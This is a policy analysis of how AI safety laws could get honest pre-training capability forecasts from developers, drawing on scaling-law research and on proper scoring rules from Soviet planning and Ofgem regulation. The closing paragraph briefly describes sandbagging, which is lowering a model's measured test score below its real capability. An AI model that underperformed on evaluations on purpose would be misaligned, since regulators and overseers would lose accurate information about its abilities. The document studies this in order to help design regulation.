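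Flyvbjerg and his coauthors compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, together worth $90 billion. They used the estimate that decision-makors had when they chose to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Most of the errors were underestimates, and they did not shrink over 70 years. The researchers argue that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the actual cost and shrink as forecasters gain experience.

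A companion study of passenger and traffic forecasts, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), is more revealing because it compares forecasters with different incentives. It covers 27 rail and 183 road projects. The rail forecasts exceeded actual traffic by 106% on average, or by 65% if two unusual German projects are included. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but the road errors went in both directions, and the forecasts were slightly too low on average. A likely reason is that rail projects usually compete harder for funding, so their promoters gain more from a high forecast. Among the explanations the researchers collected for the errors, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail but not a main cause for roads.

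Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying best explains the cost figures, but they say they haven't conclusively proved it. Their figures also fit an innocent explanation. Suppose a government has ten possible rail lines and honest but unreliable cost estimates for each. It will tend to build the lines that look cheap, including those whose estimates happened to be too low. The finished projects will run over budget on average even though nobody lied, and stronger competition for funds will make the effect worse. The most direct evidence of lying that Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss comes from interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started, but he studied only a small number of American transit projects.

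The same caution applies to AI. A developer whose estimate happens to be too low is more likely to fall under the 20% trigger. A regulator that looks only at the low filings should therefore expect more models to exceed their forecasts than to fall short of them, even if every developer is honest.

### Clustering below the threshold

A better sign of shading would be many forecasts just under 20% and very few just above it. Economists look for this pattern wherever a rule starts at a fixed number. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found it among French firms, which bunch just below 50 employees, the size at which many labor regulations begin. One would expect at least as much clustering in AI forecasts, because a developer can lower a forecast from 21% to 19% by editing a document, while a firm that really stays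 below 50 gives up the work an extra employee would have done.

Clustering wouldn't prove that developers were lying, though. A developer might reach 19% by removing hacking material from the training data, which is the kind of change the law should encourage. Since only a few companies train frontier models, it could also take years to collect enough filings to see a pattern.

None of this evidence shows that any AI developer has deliberately understated a capability forecast. Developers have had little opportunity to do so in a legal filing, because existing law seldom requires such a forecast. We can expect low forecasts because of developers' incentives and how people in other industries have responded to similar ones. That is enough reason to design a law on the assumption that some developers will understate their forecasts.

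## How accurately can capability be predicted before training?

Developers can predict a large model's loss quite accurately before training it by extrapolating from smaller models. Its test scores are harder to predict, and forecasts range from nearly exact to badly wrong, depending on the test. The best-known successes are for programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, not dangerous abilities. These forecasts also mostly describe the model at the end of pre-training, whereas the finished model is what matters for a safety law.

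### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has four steps.

1. Train several small models with the same design and data as the planned one.
2. Fit a curve that gives the loss for any amount of training compute. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.
3. Fit another curve that gives the test score for any loss.
4. Put the planned compute into the compute curve to get a loss, then put that loss into the score curve to get a score.

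Predicting a model's loss first, and then its score from that loss, is more accurate than predicting the score directly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. They missed by about 4 percentage points on average with the two-step method, and by more than 30 when they predicted the score directly from the size of the model and its data.

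Suppose the developer in the hypothetical hacking example plans to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. It trains four small models, using about a thousandth as much compute in total, and measures each one's loss on correct written solutions to the hacking tasks.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.30 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.14 | 1 |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 3 |
| 10²³ | 0.90 | 8 |
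| 10²⁶ (forecast) | 0.70 | 40 |

The losses of the small models lie on the curve

loss = 0.5 + 0.8 × (compute / 10²⁰)^(−0.1).

The 0.5 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above it. For 10²⁶ FLOP the curve gives a loss of 0.70. The scores lie on an S-shaped curve,

tasks solved = 100 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 0.66))),

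which turns a loss of 0.70 into 40 tasks.

The S-shaped curve is nearly flat for weak models and steepest at 50 tasks. For the small model with a loss of 1.14, a 5% error in the loss changes the score by less than one task. If the planned model's loss is 5% below the forecast, it scores 49 tasks instead of 40. At 6% below, it reaches 50, where the law requires a hardened data center, and at 10% below it reaches 57. Errors of this size are normal. Bhagia and colleagues' predictions of the loss on individual tests were off by an average of 5.2% for the smaller OLMo model and 6.6% for the larger one.

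The developer's curve can also fit the small models well but extrapolate badly. A curve with a floor of 0.2, a multiplier of 1.1 and an exponent of −0.065 stays within about 1% of all four small models' losses, but it predicts a loss of 0.65 for the planned model, and therefore 53 tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Curves fitted to separate samples of 128 small training runs each agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely, so their predictions diverged at larger sizes. Extrapolation worked over roughly a tenfold increase in model size, whereas the developer in the example is extrapolating over a thousandfold increase in compute.

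### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Some developers have extrapolated much further and been right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

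OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

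OpenAI did not include the 15 hardest problems in any group. Its method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, because it cannot extrapolate from a success rate of zero. OpenAI was therefore predicting how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally, and it left out the problems a safety regulator would care more about.

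The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed this trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta used one curve to predict from training compute how much probability the model would give the correct answers, and a second curve to convert that probability into a score. It fitted the first curve to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, while the large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as much. For the second curve, Meta also included results from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute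 than the small ones. The forecast was only slightly too low.

Bhagia and colleagues forecast two OLMo models' scores on eight tests by training 16 small models, in four sizes and with four amounts of data each, for less than 1% of the OLMo models' compute. On four of the tests, they predicted both models' scores to within 2 points. They did worst on ARC Challenge, which Meta had predicted well, with forecasts about 17% below the actual scores. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on the test questions would have cut this error to 1.4% for the smaller OLMo model, but it would have made the forecasts worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

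A regulator could use another of their results to decide which tests to accept forecasts for. Near the end of a small model's training, its loss on some tests still jumps around from one checkpoint to the next. Tests with more of this noise tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can measure the noise before training the large model, so it could show in advance that a test is steady enough to forecast.

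### How often does the score curve exist?

These forecasts could be unrepresentative, since researchers choose which tests to report. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed low and then shot up.

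The 39% comes from models that other researchers had already trained, so it doesn't estimate how often a leading developer's forecasts succeed. Lourie and his coauthors also say better techniques might overcome the problem. Other research gives more reason for optimism. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that test scores often follow simple curves in compute when researchers control the conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports close fits on several standard tests, including ARC Challenge, though a close fit to finished models is weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

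Those who find capability predictable and those who don't can both be right if predictability depends on keeping everything else the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that shared some tests and training data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study but didn't improve steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the models' design and the number of answer options per question. A developer that controls these details is therefore better placed to forecast than an outsider working from published results. But the forecast's reliability also depends on whoever runs the test keeping to the setup the developer assumed.

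Forecast accuracy also depends on how thoroughly developers tune the small models' training settings, such as how strongly each mistake changes the weights. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found no curve when they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size. With 64, the curve was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. A law that required small-scale experiments, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend, would therefore have to specify how thorough they should be. Otherwise, a developer could comply with four runs per size, which may be too few to reveal a curve. Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at this scale. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run of a model with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

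New training data causes a problem that more tuning can't fix. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. This no longer holds when the data differ. Developers routinely improve their data between generations, so they can't assume that the score curve from their last model still applies.

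The paper also points out that a developer doesn't need capability forecasts just to improve its model. As long as the data stays the same, a lower loss means a more capable model, even if nobody knows in advance which abilities will improve. That gives developers one more reason not to study specific dangerous abilities.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones turn out to have it, with little warning in between. Sometimes the change looks sudden only because of how researchers score the task. Suppose a hacking task takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, it completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step, it completes 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 60%. A developer that counts only completed tasks will therefore see a sudden jump,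 even though measuring individual steps would have shown steady progress.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a different way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting scores to the probability that models put on wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a 40% probability answers correctly if it splits the rest evenly among three wrong answers, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the model will distribute probability among the wrong answers.

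Better measurement doesn't make every jump disappear, as Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge, and it is hardest to apply where a law needs it most. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models can have indistinguishable scores on difficult reasoning tests, which leaves nothing to fit a curve to. The paper instead measures how well a small model predicts each piece of an expert's written solution, even if the model could never have produced that solution itself. This measure ranked 25 sets of training data as well as direct testing did, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute. To apply it to the hacking test, a developer would need experts to write out successful attacks. The result is also a ranking of training data, not a forecast that a model will solve 58 tasks.

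*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* addresses sudden abilities most directly. Its author, Gunner Levi Howe, looked inside small language models for a "precursor", a simpler mechanism that forms before the ability does. In his experiments, the precursor typically appeared after 84% of the training time the ability needed. If the same proportion held in a large training run and an ability arrived on day 90, the developer would get about two weeks' notice. But a developer making a forecast before training would have no precursor to look for, because precursors form during training.

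The paper's largest experiment, which Howe used to develop his methods, is even further from a frontier model. It consisted of 466 training runs of small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic and recognizing handwritten digits. A warning system that he had tuned to avoid false alarms stopped working when he changed how the networks trained. In one type of language model experiment, the precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability couldn't develop, although combining it with a second signal fixed this. Nobody knows the precursor for most dangerous abilities in frontier models, and a company that trains one huge model has no comparable runs in which the ability failed to appear.

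### What happens after pre-training

A forecast from small pre-trained models doesn't cover what the developer does to the large model later. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of OLMo models that had not yet gone through a last stage of pre-training. Meta found that finishing pre-training with a small amount of high-quality mathematics and code raised a small Llama 3 model's score on a school mathematics test by 24%, but the improvement on its largest model was negligible. Adding the small model's gain to a forecast for the largest model would therefore have been a mistake.

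When OpenAI released GPT-4, a forecaster could mostly ignore post-training, because the company found that it had no significant effect on the model's exam results. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1. Reinforcement learning can still be a small part of the total compute. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

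Researchers have begun to forecast these gains, but usually only after reinforcement learning has started, when the developer has already finished pre-training and chosen its data center. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip), and the second half followed the curve closely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such forecasts, when extended to twice the compute, were highly reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Hacking is probably more like coding and planning than mathematics.

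One result suggests that earlier forecasts may be possible. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models' pre-training loss with their scores after reinforcement learning and found correlations between −0.93 and −0.99, which were strongest at the largest amounts of reinforcement learning. Loss predicted scores less precisely before reinforcement learning. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could fit a curve to predict the score after reinforcement learning from the pre-training loss. It would still have to decide before pre-training how much reinforcement learning to do and which method to use.

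New methods are the hardest part to anticipate. Khatri and colleagues raised their model's predicted maximum success rate from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model. A developer's forecast made before it discovered this fix would have been 9 points too low, even if the developer had been honest and careful. They also found that some methods that look better in small experiments are worse in large ones, so a developer can't assume it will use whichever method currently leads.

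Tools and longer reasoning can improve a model after training is over. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that post-training improvements are worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In the hacking example, the compute curve gives a loss of 0.67 for five times the planned compute and 0.65 for twenty times, which would raise the forecast from 40 tasks to between 47 and 53. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on work that the developer may not have started.

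A developer could forecast the best score anyone is likely to get out of the model. *Prescriptive Scaling* similarly estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after many kinds of post-training, given their pre-training compute. This suits a law about model theft, because a thief can also train the model further. But the estimate can only reflect methods people have already used.

Published forecast errors are too few and too mixed to show that forecasts are usually too low. We should still expect forecasts that cover only pre-training to be too low for the finished model, because developers keep only the later changes that make it more capable. An honest developer that follows the standard method will therefore often end up with a model more capable than it forecast.

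### Judgment, human and artificial

A developer with no usable curve has to rely on judgment. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a forecaster would need to track everything that changes between one model and the next, including the quality of the data, design and algorithms, and would need a reliable way to predict abilities from those changes. A record of good forecasts could give some confidence, but in 2024 they found that none existed.

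Experts have been wrong about much simpler questions than how capable a model will be. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper, an influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data. As a result, early language models had too little training. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

Howe registered his predictions before running each experiment, so his paper gives a small but unusually complete record of a researcher's expectations. He expected the precursor to form even when the training data gave a model no reason to develop the ability, but it didn't form in any of the ten models he tried. He also thought his timing rule might well fail on a new type of model, but it passed. These were tiny models he had designed himself, so it would be surprising if people were better at predicting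 what a frontier model will do.

AI systems are now competitive with curve-fitting methods at predicting the rest of a training run from its early results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming that the curve stays flat, the best language model scored 0.66 for loss and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. For the rewards in reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

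This task is easier than the one a developer faces before training, because the forecasters could see the start of the run and had to predict only the loss or reward, not the model's capabilities. Information about similar runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39%. If that carries over to forecasts made before training, a company with thousands of private training records will have an advantage over any outside forecaster.

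### Which forecasts could carry legal weight?

A law could hold developers fairly strictly to a forecast of loss, provided they specify beforehand what text they will measure it on. But a low loss does not in itself harm anyone, so the forecast would mainly be useful as an early warning. If the loss in the hacking example were heading for a level 6% below the forecast, the developer would have reason to doubt its figure of 40 tasks before anyone could test the finished model.

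Forecasts of a broad test score could support a legal decision if small models already make measurable progress on the test and the developer's method has worked on an earlier model. Even then, the forecast should be a range that is far from the threshold. In the example, if a developer forecasts 10 tasks, the actual loss would have to be a quarter lower than forecast for the model to reach the threshold of 50. That margin might be enough to justify lighter duties. A forecast of 40 isn't enough, because an ordinary error would bring the model to the threshold.

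Frontier developers should not be excused from expensive precautions solely because of a forecast about a specific dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon. None of the studies discussed here predicted such an ability in a large model before training. The conditions that make forecasting fail are also all likely to be present: small models score close to zero, long tasks require every step to succeed, and performance depends heavily on post-training and tools. A law could still require developers to file their best estimates and their reasons, and punish them for lying about either.

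When two models have most things in common, predicting which will do better is easier than predicting their absolute scores. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two language models compared 36 pairs of training runs that differed in a change to the code. They correctly predicted which run would do better every time, before the change had taken effect. A developer could credibly claim that a cheaper version of an existing model, trained with the same data and methods but less compute, will be weaker than the original. A new flagship is harder to compare with an existing model because it uses new data and new post-training, and the developer can't predict their effects.

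## Can a rule make an interested forecaster report honestly?

A regulator can design a charge under which a developer does best by reporting what it believes. The standard designs, called proper scoring rules, are meant for forecasters who care only about their scores. An AI developer also cares about the precautions that its forecast will trigger, and a charge that doesn't account for this has to be enormous to work. A regulator can do much better by building into the charge what the developer would save by avoiding those precautions, but it then has to know roughly how much that is.

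### Forecasters with nothing else at stake

A proper scoring rule rewards or charges forecasters so that they get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. Some obvious rules are not proper. Suppose a regulator counts the outcome as 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and charges the developer in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the declared probability. A developer that believes the chance is 40% expects a gap of 0.48 if it declares 40% but only 0.40 if it declares 0%, so it does best by declaring 0%.

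Squaring the gap solves the problem. This is the quadratic rule, which *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. If the developer believes the chance is p and declares r, and the regulator charges S times the squared gap, then

expected charge = S × [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = S × [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²].

The first term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on what the developer declares. The second term is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. A developer that believes the probability is 40% expects to pay 0.24 S if it declares 40% and 0.28 S if it declares 20%.

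An honest developer still pays 0.24 S on average, because it doesn't know what will happen. The regulator can offset this by giving every developer a fixed refund. The refund doesn't weaken the incentive to report honestly, because it doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Adding the savings from a low forecast

In the earlier example, a forecast of 20% or more triggers $50 million of precautions. If testers find every crossing, a developer that believes the probability is 40% saves $30 million on average by declaring just under 20%. Under the quadratic rule, declaring the lower figure raises its expected charge by 0.04 S, so S has to be $750 million to deter it. If the developer reported honestly, it would then expect to pay $180 million in charges before any refund, more than three times the cost of the precautions.

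Even a charge this large doesn't deter developers whose beliefs are closer to 20%.

| Developer's belief | Saving from declaring just under 20% | Extra expected charge if S is $750 million | S needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 million | $30 million | $750 million |
| 30% | $35 million | $7.5 million | $3.5 billion |
| 25% | $37.5 million | $1.9 million | $15 billion |
| 21% | $39.5 million | $75,000 | $395 billion |

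The problem arises at 20%, where the whole $50 million duty takes effect but the squared charge for a small misstatement is tiny. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyzed this problem in general. In his example, a mayor uses a rain forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. He proved that a scoring rule that ignores what the forecaster gains from the decision can't generally keep her honest.

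Boutilier also showed that the temptation to misreport is greatest at the probability where the decision changes, which is also where a wrong decision does the least harm. Suppose the regulator chose a 20% cutoff because a crossing in an ordinary data center would do $250 million of expected damage and the precautions cost $50 million. If a developer skips the precautions, the public's expected net loss is $2.5 million when the developer believes 21%, and $50 million when it believes 40%. A regulator could reasonably accept some understatement by developers whose beliefs are just above the cutoff, but a charge that fails to deter it for every belief between 20% and 40% is too weak.

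### Removing the cliff

One remedy is a duty that rises gradually. Required spending could grow by $1.25 million for each percentage point declared, up to $50 million at 40%, and a developer whose model crosses would have to pay the rest later. With S at $750 million, a developer that believes 40% does best by declaring 35%, and one that believes 25% does best by declaring about 19%. Both still understate their forecasts, but by a predictable amount, so a regulator that knows the developer's costs can work out what it believes. This approach suits precautions that come in degrees, such as hours of outside testing, but not a hardened data center, since half of one may protect very little.

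For an all-or-nothing duty, the regulator could draw the cutoff at random after the developer files. If it draws uniformly between 0% and 40%, each point by which the developer lowers its forecast reduces its chance of having to take precautions by 2.5 points. On average that is worth $1.25 million, the same as before, so the incentives are the same too. But a developer that files 5% then has a one-in-eight chance of having to build a data center it probably doesn't need, and one that files 35% has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding the precautions. Boutilier acknowledges that someone who decides at random is committed to sometimes making the worse decision. Keeping a fixed cutoff secret helps less, since developers can guess where it is. A court might also object to using a lottery to decide who has to spend $50 million.

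Tying the charge to the cutoff looks more practical. A developer could skip the precautions by declaring under 20%, but if its model then crossed, it would pay a $200 million charge plus $50 million for late precautions. The expected cost of skipping them is therefore $250 million times the chance of crossing. At 20% that is $50 million, the same as taking the precautions on time. At 21% it is $52.5 million, so the developer does better to be honest. Nobody pays more than $250 million, whereas the quadratic rule with S at $750 million could charge a developer that declared 20% as much as $480 million and still not keep the others honest.

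This rule gives developers a reason to be honest only about which side of 20% their estimate falls on. Nothing stops a developer whose estimate is 19% from declaring 1%. The regulator could add a small quadratic charge to get accurate figures as well, because the sum of two proper rules is also proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) similarly combines a score meant to get the decision right with a smaller one meant to make the forecast accurate.

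Boutilier's general solution is to subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. A regulator could pay for the precautions itself, or charge developers that skip them a fee equal to what they save. Even a small quadratic charge would then be enough, because developers would no longer save money by misreporting. The fee would be hard to defend politically, though, because a company with a harmless model would pay for security it didn't need or receive.

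All these remedies except the secret cutoff require the regulator to know what the developer stands to gain. Suppose delays and lost sales raise the cost of the precautions from $50 million to $100 million, but the regulator still sets the extra charge at $200 million. Developers that put the chance of a crossing anywhere up to 33% will then file low. Boutilier's results suggest that such mistakes do limited damage. If the regulator knows the value of each outcome to within $20 million and consistently uses one figure, such as the middle of its range, a developer can gain at most $20 million by misreporting. But a leading developer's biggest saving is probably time, which is much harder than a building to value that closely. The regulator also has to allow for imperfect testing. If testers find only half the crossings, a developer they catch has to pay $500 million in total, instead of $250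 million, to keep the expected payment the same.

### Getting an honest score

Many filings would predict a score, not a probability. Suppose the regulator charges a developer *a* for each task by which the model exceeds the declared score and *b* for each task by which it falls short, and each point taken off the declared score saves the developer *g* in precautions. The developer considers raising its declaration by one point. This saves it *a* if the model ends up above the declared score, but costs it *b* if the model ends up below, and it loses *g* either way. Let F be the probability that the model scores no more than the declared figure. The developer should keep raising the figure until the gain equals the cost:

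a(1 − F) = bF + g, so F = (a − g) / (a + b).

The developer's best declaration is therefore a particular percentile of its own probability distribution for the score. With *a* at $4 million, *b* at $1 million and no savings, it is the 80th percentile, the score that the developer thinks the model has a one-in-five chance of exceeding. If each point cut from the declaration saves $1 million in precautions, the best declaration drops to the 60th percentile. Raising *a* to $9 million brings it back to the 80th. In the hacking example, suppose the developer's best guess is 40 tasks and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Its 80th percentile is then 48.4 tasks and its 60th is 42.5, so with *a* at $4 million, savings of $1 million per task would lower its declaration by about six tasks.

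A high percentile is more useful to a safety regulator than a best guess because the model is unlikely to exceed it. But for every $1 million a developer saves per point, the regulator has to raise *a* by $5 million to keep the declaration at the 80th percentile, or by $20 million to keep it at the 95th. If *g* is larger than *a*, the developer does best by declaring the lowest score it can.

The formula also assumes that duties rise steadily with the declared score. If the law instead requires a $50 million data center at a declared score of 50 tasks, a developer just above that threshold again has a reason to underreport. A developer with the same uncertainty whose 80th percentile is 52 could file 49 to avoid the requirement, adding only about $700,000 to its expected charges.

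### Bonuses for Soviet factories

The Soviet Union applied a rule of this kind to its factories in the 1970s. Planners needed to know in advance what each factory would produce, but managers earned bonuses for beating their targets, so they understated what their factories could do. Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), analyzed a reform that let managers choose their own targets and paid larger bonuses for higher ones. Each unit produced above the target added less to the bonus than it would have if the manager had promised it, and each unit of shortfall reduced the bonus by more than promising that unit had added.

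Suppose planners suggest a target of 80 units, and a manager knows that the factory can make 100. Each unit promised above 80 adds 10 rubles to the bonus, each unit produced beyond the promise adds 7, and each unit short of it costs 13. The manager gains 200 rubles by promising 100, but only 140 by promising 80 and producing 20 extra. Promising 110 would earn 300 and then cost 130 for the shortfall, leaving 170. If the manager is unsure what the factory can make, the best promise is again a percentile of what the manager expects, here the median. Planners could get more ambitious or more cautious promises by changing the three rates.

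Planners used a factory's current output to set its later targets, so a factory that did conspicuously well could expect them to rise. Weitzman calls this the ratchet, and he thought the reform reduced it by fixing the rates for five years at a time, but didn't remove it. An AI regulator could create a similar ratchet by adjusting new forecasts for past errors. If a developer's last model beat its forecast by eight tasks and the regulator responds by adding eight to the next forecast, the developer can offset this by filing a forecast eight lower.

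Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Reportedly, some factories already had trouble understanding it, and some planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unforeseen happened. He also suggested using it in the United States for government contractors, who have a similar reason to overstate a project's cost if they share in any savings or overruns.

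### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, sets in advance how much gas and electricity network companies may spend, and lets them keep part of what they don't spend. A company can therefore profit by exaggerating its expected costs, much as an AI developer can profit by understating capabilities. From 2005, Ofgem addressed this with the Information Quality Incentive, a menu of contracts in which each company chose its terms by filing a cost forecast.

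Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains the menu in a 2015 appeal ruling, *British Gas Trading Limited*. A company that forecast higher costs got a slightly larger allowance, because Ofgem weighted the company's forecast at 25% and its own estimate at 75%. But the company also kept a smaller share of any savings, and its upfront reward shrank or became a penalty. The figures below are in millions of pounds, for a company whose costs Ofgem estimates at £100 million.

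| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings or overspending | Upfront reward | Result if it spends 100 | Result if it spends 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | 3.1 | 1.5 | −5.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 1.7 | **1.7** | −4.3 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 0.1 | 1.5 | **−4.1** |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | −1.8 | 0.7 | −4.3 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | −3.9 | −0.6 | −5.1 |

A company that forecasts £120 million and spends £100 million comes in £5 million under its allowance. It keeps half of that £5 million and pays a £1.8 million penalty, which leaves it with £0.7 million. An accurate forecast would have left it with £1.7 million. A company does best by forecasting the amount it expects to spend, whatever that amount is.

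It doesn't do much better, however, because forecasting £110 million instead of £100 million costs the company only about £0.2 million. The quadratic charge also barely penalises small exaggerations. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) describes another version of the menu, in which a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost just £0.3 million because of its error.

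More than halfway through most of the price controls that began in 2013 and 2015, Ofgem found that companies' forecasts had exceeded their expected costs by as much as 23%. It accepted that some of the difference might reflect real improvements in efficiency. In an earlier dispute, NERA (2008), an economics consultancy, had defended the companies by arguing that underspending was no evidence of deliberate exaggeration because the menu didn't reward it. NERA was right about the menu alone, but the penalty for exaggerating was so small that a company needed only a small outside reason to do it.

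Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) proposed abolishing the menu for several such reasons. Ofgem's own cost estimate partly depended on what the companies told it, so a company might submit a high forecast hoping to raise that estimate. Companies that disliked risk might prefer a padded forecast even if it lowered their expected profit. The scheme was also hard to explain inside a company, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies tied their forecasting staff's pay to accuracy.

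Ofgem had also undermined its own rule by changing the menu after the electricity distribution companies had filed their forecasts for the period from 2015. The change let a company forecast 2.9% above Ofgem's estimate without losing money. Ofgem said that otherwise none of the companies still being assessed would have earned a reward, which would have discouraged good forecasts in future. British Gas, which pays for the networks, appealed. It argued that the change couldn't improve forecasts that companies had already filed, and would lead them to expect leniency next time. According to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, the CMA partly agreed and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million. An AI regulator that wants its formula to influence forecasts should publish it before developers file and not change it afterwards.

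Ofgem now bases a company's share of savings mainly on how confidently Ofgem can estimate the costs independently. For electricity distributors, the share ranges from 15% to 50%, whereas most previously had 53–58% (Oxera, 2021). Ofgem also applies modest rewards and penalties for the overall quality of business plans. In the latest round, Oxera (2025) reports, these ranged from a loss to a gain of about 0.12 percentage points of return on equity, and Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies had requested. After more than a decade with a truth-telling formula, Ofgem relies more on its own estimates. It can compare 14 regional electricity distributors with one another, but an AI regulator would have far fewer comparable developers.

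### When a forecast affects what happens

A regulator can only score a forecast if it sees the outcome. In the hacking example it always does, because testers measure the finished model whether or not the developer hardened its data center. If the law instead banned training when the forecast was high enough, nobody would find out whether an alarming forecast was right. The developer wants to train its model, so it wouldn't be tempted to exaggerate, but a rival asked for a second opinion could give an alarming forecast without any risk of being proved wrong.

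Research on decision scoring rules offers a fix for this. As *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes, the decision maker chooses at random, gives every option some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the option it chose. If a regulator randomly let through one in ten of the training runs it would otherwise ban, it would multiply the charges for those runs by ten. The mathematics is sound, but no regulator should allow a model it believes to be dangerous just to score a forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the random choice by making two or more forecasters compete, so that one gains what another loses. However, it assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, and a rival AI company would also profit from a competitor's ban.

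Developers can also change the outcome they forecast. Weitzman pointed out that a factory could work harder to reach its target, and a developer can adjust post-training to land near its declared score. The public benefits if this limits what the model can do, but if it lowers only the test score, the developer has reduced its charge by sandbagging, which means deliberately showing less capability than the model has.

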